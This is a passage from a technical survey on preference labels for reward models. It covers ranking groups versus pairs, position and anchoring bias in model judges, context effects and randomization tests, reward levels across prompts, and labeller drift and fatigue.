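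Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, were the first to prove a limit that improves with group size. Their algorithm chooses which responses to show, adding responses to a group as long as they don't lower the average uncertainty that the ranking would address. If it collects T rankings of K responses, each with d features, the expected loss of reward from using the fitted model to choose responses is at most about

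$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Moving from pairs to groups of eight would halve this limit, as would collecting four times as many pairs. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, so it remains possible that larger groups help more than their limit implies.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, performance improved with larger groups, and splitting the rankings into pairs worked better than using the full likelihood. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result about precision, which applies when the number of labels is very large. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) gives another reason to consider splitting, by proving that an algorithm based on split pairs can find the best item efficiently under many random utility models, including ones that violate IIA.

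All these guarantees assume that labellers rank nine responses as reliably as two. Katkuri and colleagues tested group size with a GPT-5.6 model that ranked images of a robot arm's progress. In each round of training, the model labelled either four pairs or four larger groups of randomly drawn images. The table shows how often the trained robot completed each task when the reward model used the full Plackett-Luce likelihood for the rankings.

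| Labels in each round | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 4 rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 4 rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |

If the images are similar in quality, a ranking of five should provide about as much information as 5.4 pairs, so the last row had far more information in principle. But success rose steadily with group size only for the door. Each figure averages five training runs, with standard errors of up to about 20 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. The judge may also have ranked larger groups less accurately, but Katkuri and colleagues did not measure its accuracy at each size.

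### Are the lower places noisier?

When economists fit the Plackett-Luce model to only the first places in people's rankings, then add second places, then third places, the estimated differences between options often shrink. Hausman and Ruud (1987) observed this in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, and later studies also found it. People seem to choose their favourites carefully and order the rest more carelessly.

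Many researchers have attributed this to the mental effort of ranking several options. Yan and Yoo (2014) show in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* that the same pattern can arise when people are equally careful throughout. In their example, each person draws one utility for each of three options and ranks the options by those utilities without error. The average utilities are 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the noise has the same variance as the Plackett-Luce model assumes but a different shape.

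| Shape of the noise | Estimates from first places | Estimates from full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.21 and 1.27 | 1.85 and 0.88 |
| Normal | 2.33 and 1.30 | 1.97 and 0.95 |

The estimates fall by 15% to 31% when the analyst adds the second place, even though the labellers are no less careful. These are the values that unlimited data would give, so collecting more rankings would not remove the drop. Shrinking estimates are therefore weak evidence that labellers are careless about lower places.

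The pair-order test for context effects is a cleaner check because it doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. Suppose C beats D 75% of the time when labellers see only those two responses. If C beat D only 65% of the time in rankings of nine, that would show that the larger group had changed the judgement, and the estimated difference in reward would drop from 1.10 to 0.62. If the better response's win rate fell by a similar amount in many pairs, that would suggest extra noise rather than a context effect that favours particular responses.

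### Time and fatigue

Larger groups take longer to rank because there is more to read and because they require more comparisons per response. A labeller who compares two responses at a time may need 5 comparisons to order four responses (about 1.3 per response) and 19 to order nine (about 2.1 per response). Few people can keep nine long answers in mind, so labellers will probably reread some.

No published study appears to measure how group size affects the time people take to rank AI responses or their error rate. OpenAI chose large groups to speed up collection, but collection speed depends on reading time as well as the number of pairs. Zhu and colleagues cite older psychological research on the limits of human memory, including a recommendation to rank no more than seven options. That research concerns items in general, and a paragraph is harder to remember than a single word or number.

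A small increase in noise could cancel the benefit of larger groups. Information falls with the square of the noise, so a labeller whose utilities are 20% noisier provides about 30% less information from the same ranking. When the responses are equally good, a ranking of nine gives 43% more information per response read than a ranking of four, but this advantage would disappear if labellers were 20% noisier with nine responses. Rankings of nine would give less information per response read than pairs only if labellers were more than about 66% noisier. Developers could measure the effects of group size cheaply by asking labellers to repeat some groups of each size and recording how long they take.

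### Position bias in model judges

The order of the responses can affect a model judge's choice. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, changed the order and counted how often six judges still chose the same response. The judges did so in 57% to 83% of cases when there were two responses, but most did so in less than 50% when there were three or four.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a judge that chooses at random repeats its choice half the time with two answers but only a quarter of the time with four. Suppose a judge has a stable favourite in a share s of groups and otherwise picks at random. It repeats its choice with probability

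$$s + \frac{1-s}{K}.$$

GPT-4o kept its choice in 78% of pairs, which implies that s is 0.55. With four answers and the same s, it would keep its choice 66% of the time. For five of the six judges, this calculation predicts a rate of at least 64% with four answers. Since most judges kept their choice less than 50% of the time, chance doesn't seem to account for the whole decline.

The remaining decline may still come from how close the best responses are in quality, rather than from the number of responses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that position bias is strongest when responses are close in quality, and the best two responses tend to be closer in larger groups. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding obviously poor responses to a fixed pair, which would make the group larger without making the best two any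 closer.

The judges that Ye and colleagues tested are now old, and more recent studies don't appear to measure how position bias changes with group size. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17. The paper concludes that the bias depends on the judge, but a difference of four questions out of 29 could easily be chance. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared ways of asking a judge to order a list. Asking directly for the whole list produced the most position bias, and a method with an intermediate step produced the least.

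Correcting for order also takes more queries as the number of responses grows. A developer can show a pair in both orders with two queries, while nine responses have 362,880 orders. Rotating the list is a compromise that puts each response in every position once with nine queries. But rotation keeps most responses next to the same neighbours, so any effect of reading one particular response right after another remains.

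### Comparing groups of different sizes

If labellers agree less about groups of nine responses than groups of four in a developer's old data, the difference may come from the difficulty of the prompts rather than the size of the groups. Suppose two labellers agree about a pair of responses 80% of the time on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones, whatever the group size. If 80% of the groups of four come from easy prompts and 80% of the groups of nine come from hard ones, agreement will be 76% in the smaller groups and 64% in the larger ones.

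Group size can easily be confounded with the prompt, the labeller or the source of the responses. A developer may request more responses when the early ones are poor, give large groups to experienced labellers, or use more models to fill large groups. Adjusting for these factors helps only if the developer recorded them, whereas choosing the group size K at random makes them similar on average across sizes.

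Even with random assignment, the effect of using nine responses instead of four is clearly defined only if we also specify how the five extra responses are chosen. They could be fresh samples from the same model, weak answers from an older one or near-copies of the first four, and each choice could affect the labels differently. With best-of-K labels, for example, fresh samples from a model that usually writes the majority's favourite kind of answer raise the threshold below which the majority's preference is reversed. Katkuri and colleagues drew every image at random from the same pool, whether the judge ranked three, four or five.

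## Effects that can be estimated within a group

A developer can use ranked groups to estimate a response's average rank, the chance that it ranks above another response, the effect of replacing one of the other responses in its group, or a reward difference that holds in every group. Some of these estimates require much stronger assumptions than others.

Suppose ten labellers, five of them experts, each rank one group of three responses to the same prompt. Every group contains responses A and B. The third response is a long answer (L), a short one (S) or an off-topic one (O). The developer assigns it at random, separately among the experts and the other labellers, with fixed numbers of each. These are the rankings, best first:

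| Third response | Experts | Other labellers |
|---|---|---|
| L | A, B, L and L, A, B | L, A, B and L, A, B |
| S | B, A, S and S, B, A | A, B, S and B, S, A |
| O | B, A, O | A, B, O |

### A response's average place

Let $q(c)$ be the share of response $y$'s groups in which its companions are $c$, and let $R(y;c)$ be its place beside them. Its expected place, with companions drawn as in the data, is

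$$\mu(y) = \sum_c q(c)\,E[R(y;c)].$$

A's ten places add up to 19, so the estimate of its average place is 1.9. The developer needs full rankings, partial interference and random assignment of companions, but no choice model. If companions change how labellers judge A, the average includes those changes. The same reasoning applies in conjoint experiments. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, a difference between observed averages in these experiments identifies an effect averaged over competing profiles.

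The result applies only to the mix of companions in the data. A's average rank is 1.75 in groups with L, 2.25 with S and 1.5 with O, so a developer who had included S more often would have found a worse average for the same text.

Best-of-K labels give A's chance of winning, here 30%, but not its average place. A response that loses could be in any place from second to $K$th, so if it wins with probability $p$, its average place is between $2-p$ and $K-(K-1)p$. For A, with $K=3$, that is between 1.7 and 2.4.

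Atsusaka derives limits of this kind for the effect of a treatment on incomplete rankings, such as ballots on which voters may rank only three of ten candidates. Dropping the voters who left a candidate unranked can bias the estimated effect, because the treatment may change who ranks that candidate. The error would be extreme with best-of-K labels, because A's average place would be exactly 1 if the developer kept only the groups where A's place was known.

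### The order of two responses

The chance that $y$ ranks above $y'$, averaged over the other responses $d$ in their groups, is

$$\theta(y,y') = \sum_d q(d)\,P(y \text{ above } y' \text{ beside } d),$$

where $q(d)$ is now the share of groups containing both $y$ and $y'$ in which the others are $d$. A ranks above B in six of the ten groups, so the estimate is 60%. This again requires random assignment but no choice model. The labels must record the order of $y$ and $y'$, though the order of the rest doesn't matter.

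With best-of-3 labels, A and B would have three wins each and look equally good, because the labels omit their order in the four groups that the third response won. A was ahead of B in three of those four. In general, $\theta$ is at least the chance that $y$ wins and at most 1 minus the chance that $y'$ wins. Here the limits are 30% and 70%.

### Swapping one companion

For an outcome $Y$, the effect of replacing companion $b$ with companion $a$, while the other companions $d$ stay the same, is

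$$\Delta = E[Y(y; a, d)] - E[Y(y; b, d)].$$

The developer needs some groups with $a$ and others with $b$, assigned to labellers at random. In larger groups, the effect may depend on $d$, so the developer must either hold $d$ fixed or average over it in the same way for $a$ and $b$.

Replacing S with L has a different effect on each outcome:

| Outcome | With S | With L |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
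| A's average place | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| A ranks above B | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Best-of-K labels are enough to estimate the effect on winning, which is zero here. But wins and places also reflect competition between responses, so only the pair-order test in the last row isolates a context effect.

### A reward difference for every group

A reward model needs a difference $r_y - r_{y'}$ that applies whatever else is in the group:

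$$\log \frac{P_S(y \text{ wins})}{P_S(y' \text{ wins})} = r_y - r_{y'} \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ containing both}.$$

This equation is IIA in logarithms. If it holds, best-of-K labels are enough.

If it fails, no such number exists. Suppose that, with many more labellers, A ranked above B 80% of the time when L was in the group and 40% of the time when S was. The log-odds would be 1.39 with L and −0.41 with S. A developer who used L in 90% of groups and S in the rest would find A ahead 76% of the time overall, while one who used L in 10% would find it ahead 44% of the time. Both averages are correct for their own data, but a reward model fitted to the first dataset would score A higher, and one fitted to the second would score B higher.

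Models with weaker restrictions than IIA can also make predictions about new groups. In the context-dependent random utility model, each companion raises or lowers a response's utility by a fixed amount, and the amounts add up. With $n$ responses, this requires $n(n-1)$ numbers instead of $n$, or 12 instead of 4 for four responses. The difference in utility between two responses varies with their companions, but the model can still predict it for new combinations of responses already in the data.

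| Quantity | Is a best-of-K label enough? | Restriction on context effects | Where the result applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average place | No, it gives only limits | None | The mix of companions in the data |
| Chance that $y$ ranks above $y'$ | No, it gives only limits | None | The other responses shown with both |
| Effect of swapping a companion | Only for the chance of winning | None | That swap, beside the other companions used |
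| Reward difference | Yes, under IIA | IIA or a similar restriction | Every group, if the restriction holds |

### When groups depend on the labeller

Random assignment matters because a link between labellers' tastes and the groups they see can look like a context effect. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with people choosing a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Nobody chooses a fish, and offering one doesn't change anyone's choice.

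Cat people see only a cat and a dog three-quarters of the time, and see a fish as well the rest of the time. For dog people these proportions are reversed. Cat people and dog people each make half of the choices between two pets, and a dog wins 50% of these. Dog people make 90% of the choices among three pets, and a dog wins 70% of these. Across the whole population, a dog would win 62.5% of the time with or without the fish, so the fish only seems to make dogs more attractive.

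Inverse probability weighting can correct this. It weights each choice by 1 divided by the chance that this kind of person would see this set of options. In the two-pet data, cat people get a weight of 4/3 and dog people a weight of 4, which restores the population's one-to-three mix and the figure of 62.5%. The method works only if the recorded characteristics explain how people came to see their options, and if every kind of person had some chance of seeing every set.

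Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of the same problem in two San Francisco travel surveys often used to study context effects. A model with context effects fitted the choices much better than one without them. Once the models included travellers' characteristics, the improvement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08 for travel to work and 0.36 for shopping). The compilers had used some of those characteristics to decide which options each person had. Walking, for example, was an option only for trips under four miles. In hotel booking data, however, the context effects remained significant.

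Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that this kind of confounding can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if every person obeys IIA. Without information about the labellers, a developer therefore can't tell a context effect from a biased assignment of groups. The risk is greatest when a system picks responses to suit each user and then asks that user to rank them.

### How many compositions the data must cover

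Random assignment doesn't help with a composition that never occurs. Positivity requires each composition in a comparison to have some chance of appearing beside the response in question. If there are H types of response, the number of possible compositions for the K − 1 companions is

$$\binom{K+H-2}{H-1}.$$

Three companions have 4 possible compositions when there are two response types and 35 when there are five. Eight companions and five types give 495. A developer who wants to study each of the five types alongside each of those 495 compositions must estimate 2,475 averages.

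Random sampling covers these compositions very unevenly. Suppose the five types are equally common and a developer collects 10,000 groups of nine, which contain about 18,000 responses of each type. The most common compositions have two companions from each of three types and one from each of the other two, and each of these compositions would appear beside a given type about 230 times. The chance that all eight companions belong to one particular type is 1 in 390,625, so that composition would probably never appear beside a given type.

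Grouping responses into types by their attributes makes estimation more manageable. If the developer records only whether each companion cites sources, eight companions have nine possible compositions instead of 495. If each text were treated separately, most sets of companions would appear once or not at all. This grouping requires Li and colleagues' assumption that companions of the same type are interchangeable. Finer types make the assumption more believable but leave fewer observations of each composition.

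A developer can also choose the compositions in advance. Xu and Basse use integer programming to find the mix of groups that gives as many units as possible one of the two exposures being compared. In some of their simulations, this raised the chance of detecting an effect by 80 percentage points over simpler valid designs. They warn that maximising the total alone can give nearly every unit the same exposure. It can also give each exposure only to units of a different type, in which case their test can't detect any effect.

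### Estimating the effect of a companion

Li and colleagues' estimator, which they developed for roommates, weights each outcome by how likely it was to appear in the data. Let $n_a$ be the number of units of type $a$, and let $\pi_a(c)$ be the chance that such a unit has companions of composition $c$. The estimated average outcome is

$$\hat{Y}_a(c) = \frac{1}{n_a\,\pi_a(c)} \sum_{i \text{ of type } a \text{ with } c} Y_i.$$

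If the design fixes the number of groups of each composition, $n_a \pi_a(c)$ equals the number of units in the sum, and the estimator becomes an ordinary average. The estimated effect of changing composition is then the difference between two averages. To combine types, Li and colleagues weight each type's difference by that type's share of the units.

Their estimate of the variance for one type is

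$$\frac{s_a^2(c)}{n_a(c)} + \frac{s_a^2(c')}{n_a(c')},$$

where $s_a^2(c)$ is the sample variance of the outcomes and $n_a(c)$ the number of units. The true variance is smaller if the effect differs between units. Nobody can estimate that difference from units that each appear with only one composition, so the formula errs on the side of caution on average.

Places and wins don't fit this framework exactly, because it assumes that a unit's outcome is fixed once the composition of its group is set. Suppose two plain responses each came first in a group with two other plain responses and an improved one. If the developer had put them in the same group, they couldn't both have come first, even with the same types of companions. The estimator still gives an unbiased average over the groups that the design could have produced, but the usual standard errors are no longer justified.

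Whether A ranks above B is a safer outcome, because A and B appear in every group. With this outcome, each labeller in the example is one unit, whose type is "expert" or "other" and whose exposure is the third response, S or L. Replacing S with L raises the share of experts who rank A above B from 0 to 1, and the share of other labellers who do so from 1/2 to 1. The average difference is 0.75, and the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.25.

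Each average comes from only two people, so an estimate three standard errors from zero is not decisive. The formula gives a standard error of zero for the experts' result because the two experts who saw L agreed with each other, as did the two who saw S.

### An exact test

*Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (Basse, Ding and colleagues, 2021) provides a test that remains valid in such small samples. For the ten rankings, the null hypothesis is that every labeller would put A and B in the same order whether they appear with L or with S. The test has four steps.

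1. Keep only the eight labellers who saw L or S, the focal units. The hypothesis doesn't say what the two labellers who saw O would have done beside L or S.
2. Calculate the observed difference, 0.75.
3. Reassign L and S among the focal units in every way the design allows, keeping each labeller's order of A and B unchanged, as the hypothesis implies. The four experts allow six assignments and the four other labellers another six, so there are 36 in total.
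4. Count the assignments that give a difference of at least 0.75. Both experts assigned L must have put A first, which happens in one of the six assignments. Both other labellers assigned L must also have put A first, which happens in three of the six. Together, that makes 3 of the 36.

The p-value is 3/36, or about 8%. The evidence is suggestive but much weaker than three standard errors implied.

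Step 3 must reassign L and S separately within each type of labeller. Shuffling all eight together would allow 70 assignments and give a p-value of 5/70, or 7%, but 34 of those assignments could not occur under this design. In experiments that form groups, careless shuffling can produce impossible groups. Basse and colleagues describe a shuffle in which three students of one type would each need exactly one roommate of that type, which is impossible because such students come in pairs.

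Shuffling within types also takes much less computing than generating complete random allocations and discarding those that change the set of focal units. For eight groups of four, drawing enough valid allocations for one test with discarding would have taken over 400 hours.

Basse and colleagues applied the test to the same informatics students as Li and colleagues, comparing students with no Gaokao roommates with those who had three. Having three Gaokao roommates lowered grades by an estimated 0.32 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.65, p = 0.03). The separate results for recommended students (p = 0.058) and Gaokao students (p = 0.22) were not significant at the 5% level, although Li and colleagues had found both significant. Basse and colleagues suggest that the earlier analysis relied on a large-sample approximation that may not suit so few students.

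The strict null hypothesis is that the change of companion affects no labeller. Rejecting it shows that some labellers responded but doesn't establish the average effect. With a rescaled test statistic, the procedure is also approximately valid, in large samples, for the hypothesis that the average effect is zero. If the types are too coarse, the developer can still test whether any change of companions within the compared compositions matters, but a rejection won't identify which change mattered.

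### What pairs cannot reveal about correlated tastes

The correlated probit model avoids assuming IIA by giving the responses' utilities a joint normal distribution, with an average for each response and a covariance for each pair. Two responses have a positive covariance if labellers who like one more than average also tend to like the other more than average, as with near-duplicates. The model is still a random utility model, so it rules out context effects.

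Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that pairwise labels can't identify the covariances, however many labels there are. If response $i$ has average utility $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_{ii}$, and its covariance with $j$ is $\sigma_{ij}$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ii}+\sigma_{jj}-2\sigma_{ij}}}\right),$$

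where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the averages are zero, the fraction is zero and every pair splits 50:50, whatever the covariances. Best-of-three labels do reveal a difference. The table assumes zero averages, equal variances and a response C whose utility is independent of the other two.

| Correlation between A and B | Every pair | A best of three | B best of three | C best of three |
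|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50:50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50:50 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Almost 1 | 50:50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The problem also arises when the averages aren't zero. With three responses, pairs supply only three probabilities, but the model has four unknowns, even after we ignore the overall level and scale of utility, which never affect a choice. In a related result, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous pairwise labels reveal the overall direction of preference but can't separate explanations of disagreement that predict the same pairwise results, even if the developer combines labels from many queries.

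Best-of-three labels fill the gap when the developer also has pairwise labels. If B beats C, then either B is the best of the three or A ranks above both. Therefore

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \text{ beats } C) - P(B \text{ is best of three}).$$

The same subtraction gives the probabilities of all six orders. Best-of-three labels alone would not be enough, because they give only two independent probabilities for the four unknowns. The subtraction works only if B beats C as often in a pair as in a group of three, and a context effect could make those rates differ.

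The proof for three responses is geometric. Only differences in utility matter, so a labeller's three utilities reduce to a point in a plane. Three lines each mark where two of the utilities are equal. They meet at a single point and divide the plane into six wedges, one for each order of the responses. The labellers' points form an oval, bell-shaped cloud in this plane.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues stretch the plane until the cloud is round, which moves the lines but doesn't change the share of labellers in each wedge. Each pairwise probability then gives the distance from the cloud's centre to one line. Given those distances, the share of labellers between two lines determines the angle between them. Comparing these angles with the original ones shows how much the plane had to be stretched, and so the cloud's original shape, which gives the covariances. The position of the cloud's centre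 gives the averages. With more than three responses, the same method works on each set of three, and overlapping sets put all the results on a common scale.

They also give an algorithm whose data requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. The requirement includes a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where every ordering of three responses has probability at least $\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed 1/6, this factor is at least $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. The result therefore shows how the requirement grows, but not how many labels a developer should collect.

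In simulations with zero averages and strong correlations, a probit model trained on best-of-three choices correctly predicted 79% of a person's remaining preferences from their ranking of four other items. The pairwise probit and the logit model, which satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), were right 50% of the time.

The gains on real data were much smaller. The researchers tested the models on rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films, in 16 combinations of dataset and settings. The best-of-three probit was 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the pairwise probit in every combination. But its median accuracy, rounded to the nearest point, equalled the logit model's in 14 combinations, was 2 points higher in one and was 1 point lower in the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that differences in average popularity dominate these datasets.

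Correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The best-of-three probit picked sea urchin and tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion, but people who like it tend to be less keen on tuna, so this menu included the favourite of more people in the test data.

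## Comparisons across groups and dependence between groups

Rankings order the responses to a single prompt, but developers also use rewards to compare responses to different prompts. For example, a developer building a training set may score every response to thousands of prompts and keep the top 30%. Rankings alone can't support comparisons across prompts, however many the developer collects.

### The free constant for each prompt

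Suppose a reward model adds some number $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$. This multiplies every worth by $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels at each place in the ranking:

$$\frac{e^{r_i + c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{r_k + c(x)}} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

The same is true of any random utility model, because raising all of a group's utilities by the same amount doesn't change their order. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore conclude that labels identify the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, but not the rewards' levels.

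Suppose two answers to a cooking question have rewards of 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question have rewards of 0 and −1. Adding 5 to both tax rewards doesn't change the probability of any ranking of answers to the same question, but it moves the tax answers from the bottom of the combined list to the top. Even the reward gaps between answers to the same question are comparable across questions only if labellers are equally consistent on both. If they choose more erratically on tax questions, the fitted gap between two tax answers shrinks.

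The constant doesn't affect the choice of the best of N responses to one prompt, or the usual training objectives. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that one could change a prompt's average reward at will without changing the optimal policy, so a low average doesn't show that a prompt is difficult. The constant also complicates bias tests that score one response under two versions of a prompt, such as versions that describe the user differently. A gap between the scores may only reflect a difference between the two constants, which Bradley-Terry training leaves unidentified, according to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026).

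A trained reward model assigns a level to every prompt, because one network scores the responses to all of them. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared these levels with people's ratings. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, differences between prompts explained almost none of the variation in the ratings but 34% to 64% of the variation in the scores of six reward models.

### Linking groups through shared responses

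Separate groups for the same prompt can share a scale if they share responses. Without shared responses, their scales are independent. Suppose one group contains A, B and C, with fitted worths in the ratio 4:2:1, and another contains D, E and F, with worths in the same ratio. Multiplying all the worths in the second group by 10 changes no predicted ranking, so we can't tell from the labels whether A is better than D.

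Now suppose the second group contains C, D and E instead, again with worths in the ratio 4:2:1. C belongs to both groups, so if E has worth 1, then D has 2, C has 4, B has 8 and A has 16. The model predicts that A beats E 94% of the time, although no labeller has seen them together.

A shared response makes the worths identifiable in principle, but whether their estimates are finite also depends on the results. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* restates a condition that Ford proved in 1957 for pairwise comparisons. In every split of the responses into two sets, some response in each set must have beaten one in the other. If C, D and E never beat A or B, the likelihood keeps rising as the worths of A and B grow, so the fit has no finite solution. Similar results hold for the Plackett-Luce model.

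Groups for different prompts share no responses, so no comparisons link the responses to one prompt with those to another. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about kinds of task. If labellers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a program. A neural network will still score both, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classical theory doesn't apply directly to one network shared by all prompts and responses. Using a shared network links the prompts through the assumption that features such as accuracy have similar value across them.

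Links also fail if a shared response's worth changes between groups. Suppose C is worth twice as much as E, but appears to be worth four times as much when grouped with weak responses. Chaining the comparisons then gives A 16 times the worth of E, when the true figure is 8. Sharing a second response, B, gives a partial check, because the ratio of B's worth to C's should be the same in both groups. But the check misses the error if the weak responses raise the apparent worth of B and C by the same factor. Labelling A and E in the same group would reveal the error.

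### Three possible anchors

A developer could try to make rewards comparable across prompts by putting the same stock reply, such as "I can't help with that", in every group and setting its reward to zero. This works only if the reply is equally good for every prompt, but a refusal is a better answer to a request for a poison than to a request for a recipe.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a more flexible version. For each of 378 prompts, two small language models wrote 12 reference responses, and the researchers subtracted the references' average reward model score from the scores of four other responses that people had rated from 0 to 4. They then kept the top 30% of all the rated responses. With the original scores, the selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtraction can't change the order within a prompt, but it lowered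 the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

Three of the six models were trained only on pairs, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their scores must therefore have contained useful information about levels, although pairwise labels don't determine levels. A network that learns that accurate answers win may score every answer to a prompt highly when all are accurate. Subtracting the reference average removes some of that information along with the arbitrary constant.

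Absolute scores are a more direct anchor. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average reward towards its average rating. For the larger model, the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points but lowered accuracy on pairs within a prompt from 76.1% to 75.3%. In a preliminary test, language models trained on better-selected data showed no improvement, so the practical benefit remains uncertain.

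A third anchor is to ask whether each response is acceptable. If $\tau$ is the labeller's standard, a natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model is

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{w}{w + \tau}.$$

The standard behaves like an imaginary response that appears in every group. Suppose its worth is $\tau = 1$. A response to one prompt that 80% of labellers accept then has worth 4, and a response to a second prompt that 20% accept has worth 0.25. If labellers were twice as strict on the second prompt, so that $\tau = 2$ there, the second response's worth would be 0.5. Asking labellers whether they accept a response therefore fixes the constant only if the standard is the same for every prompt. There must also be some acceptances and some rejections, for the same reason as in Ford's condition.

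An annotator's standards can change from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, one of two annotators labelled 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. Because the examples came in random order, the drift affected comparisons between kinds of paper less than it affected the overall rate.

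The standards a model judge applies can also change. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight older models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4. The note lowered average scores by a statistically clear margin for seven of the eight models. It cut the share of texts scoring at least 4 by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

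A fixed cut-off on the reward scale is also unstable. In the *Poolwise* experiments, for five of the six models, the cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of a dataset kept 46% to 60% in a related dataset.

### When one task affects the next

Partial interference can fail when a labeller works through dozens of groups and carries over a standard, tires or learns.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's previous label predicted the next one after controlling for the correct answer. In two tasks with two possible answers, careful workers tended to switch away from their last answer. When scoring translations, workers tended to stay close to their last score. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a highly scored translation than after a poorly scored one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only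 reduced the gap to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, which turns a shared bias into noise that averages out.

Annotators sometimes notice the effect themselves. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

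If a labeller carries over a standard from one group that raises or lowers every response in the next group equally, the effect cancels from the ranking, just as a prompt constant does. Rankings are therefore safer than scores against this kind of carry-over, but not if the labeller starts looking for a particular fault, such as invented citations.

Choices may also influence later choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and explain their choices, but on some trials showed them the rejected response as if they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu cites earlier research in which people whose choices between faces had been swapped carried the altered preference into later choices, but didn't test for this with AI responses.

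Quality can also decline over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, and two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. Later batches were more spread out over time and coincided with university deadlines, so the study can't separate fatigue from a change in how the students worked.

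### What clustering can repair

Standard errors clustered by labeller allow for any correlation among one person's labels, but not for correlation between labellers who share an employer, instructions or working conditions. In a hypothetical example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), 1,000 labellers contribute one label each and work in teams of 200. A correlation of 0.1 within teams reduces their labels to the equivalent of about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among people who label AI responses.

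Clustering by team would correct the standard error but wouldn't remove a bias. Suppose distressing work makes labellers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting response, and a fifth of labels come from people in that state. The comforting response gains 3 percentage points on average, however many labels the developer collects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis to test and don't report evidence that it has happened.

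Some methods allow interference between clusters. Leung (2025), in *Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference*, studies trials in which, for example, mosquitoes fly between treated and untreated areas. The method needs a measure of distance, and interference must fade quickly as distance grows. In $d$ dimensions, the influence of everything more than a distance $r$ away must shrink at least as fast as $r^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma > d$. Larger clusters reduce the bias because fewer units are near a boundary, but they also mean fewer clusters, which makes the estimate less precise.

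A labeller's queue of tasks is one-dimensional, so the combined influence of all tasks more than $r$ places away must fall faster than $1/r$. Suppose a developer randomly assigns one of two sets of instructions to each block of ten tasks, and the old instructions still influence the first two tasks after a switch. Dropping the first two tasks of every block would lose 20% of the data. Leung's estimator drops units only where a neighbouring cluster has a different treatment, so here it would drop two tasks after each actual switch, or about 10% of the data. Blocks of 20 would halve the loss again but leave half as many blocks to compare.

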